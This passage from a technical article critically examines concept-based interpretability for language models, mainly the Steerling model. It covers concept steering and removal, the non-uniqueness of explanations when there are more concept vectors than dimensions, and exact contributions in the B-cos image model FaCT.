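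After the main training run, adding a concept's vector never activated the concept for roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, at any strength Madsen and colleagues tried. The part of the model that detected these concepts did not respond to their vectors. The further training therefore rewarded the model for activating a concept when its vector was added and for writing words typical of it. After such training, a high steering score is evidence of good control, but weaker evidence that the concept matters when nobody is steering, because the added vector can change the token scores through the hidden state whether or not the concept activates. Steering with a different concept's vector would be a useful comparison, but Madsen and colleagues report no such test.

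### Removing a concept

Nguyen also describes removing the tenant-landlord concept from the model's reply to a person whose landlord is withholding a deposit. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes suppressing the concepts behind harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives. In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues explain how to remove a concept but report scores only for steering towards one.

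Their method adds the concept's vector with a minus sign and also lowers the score of every token $v$ that the vector favours:

$$\ell_v\;\rightarrow\;\ell_v-s\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(W_v^\top e_c),$$

where $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1 and $s$ is the strength. This makes related words rarer even if the model never relied on the concept, so a successful removal would prove little about its normal role. It would be more informative to set the concept's activation to zero, hold the rest of the sum fixed, and check whether the model gets worse mainly on passages about that concept.

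### More concepts than dimensions

The number of concepts creates a further problem, which Madsen and colleagues do not discuss but which follows from linear algebra. Steerling has 134,928 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Whenever there are more vectors than dimensions, some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero:

$$\sum_i a_iv_i=0.$$

Adding a multiple of these coefficients to the activations changes the explanation but leaves the hidden state and every token's score unchanged. Steerling has at least 130,832 independent sets of such coefficients. The random-concept theorem relies on a similar fact, that enough arbitrary directions can express any linear score.

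A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for "sport", (0, 1) for "law" and (1, 1) for "sports law". If the hidden state is (1, 1) and a token's weights are (2, 1), its score is 3, and many sets of activations explain it:

| Sport | Law | Sports law | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 |

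The model computes one set of activations, but every set gives the same score, so the exact sum isn't evidence that this set is right. Swapping the names "sport" and "law" would not change any number.

Steerling's activations cannot be negative, which rules out some alternatives, such as explaining a text by minus one unit of "sport". This constraint does not rule out any of the three rows above. Positive activations can still cancel each other if their vectors point in opposite directions.

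Sparsity does more to make the explanation unique. After the further training, each token's explanation uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts. Two such explanations of the same hidden state would differ by a combination of at most 64 known and 256 discovered vectors that adds up to zero. For vectors in general position, no such combination exists, so the explanation would be unique. The discovered vectors barely meet this condition, because Madsen and colleagues save memory by confining them all to the same 256 dimensions, where any 257 vectors are dependent. But the argument assumes that the concepts add up exactly to the hidden state. If a residual makes up the difference, any choice of 160 concepts gives an exact explanation. Even without a residual, sparsity could determine the numbers in the explanation but not the concepts' names.

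Of these constraints, only supervision involves the names. It ties the activation of "law" to passages with that label, which rules out a simple exchange with "sport". The labels apply to whole passages, however, and training compares them with a combined probability,

$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the concept's activation at masked token $t$. An activation of 0.994 at one token satisfies the label, but so does 0.05 at each of 100 tokens, which also gives 0.994. The total activation is then 5 instead of about 1, so the concept's stated contribution to the passage could be several times larger with no change in the concept loss. The labels also don't apply to the discovered concepts, which make up three quarters of the total.

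### Exact sums in an image model

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier whose concept contributions also add up exactly to the class score, but without a residual. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network supplies the concepts, and the later layers receive only its output. In one example, a yellow-colour concept accounts for 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus".

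The sums are exact because the model uses B-cos layers. In one common setting, a unit with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 multiplies its usual output, $w^\top x$, by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the input $x$. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the input's parts, with weights that depend on the input. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues multiply these weights through the layers to get each concept's contribution to the score and each pixel's contribution to each concept.

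We still can't use an exact contribution of this kind to predict what happens when someone removes the concept. Suppose $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and two concepts have the values 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, the output is 5, and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. If we set the first concept to zero, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output falls to 2.56, a drop of 2.44, although the concept's contribution was 1.8. In Steerling's final step the weights are fixed, so removing a concept there lowers the score by exactly its stated contribution.

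FaCT's concepts are not named in advance, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure their consistency instead. They use another image network, DINOv2, to check whether the image regions that activate a concept resemble one another more than random regions do. This can show that a concept stands for one kind of thing, such as a ship's mast, but a person still has to name it. The researchers report that users found these concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods.

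### A text model with a handful of names

Concept names are easiest to check when there are few of them. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for specific text collections. According to Madsen and colleagues, the concepts for the news collection AGNews were categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. AGNews articles already have category labels of this kind, so anyone can compare a "sport" activation with a label that the model didn't produce. Madsen and colleagues consider such concept sets too narrow for a general language model. Their own set has 33,732 names, but people have examined the evidence for only 100 of them.
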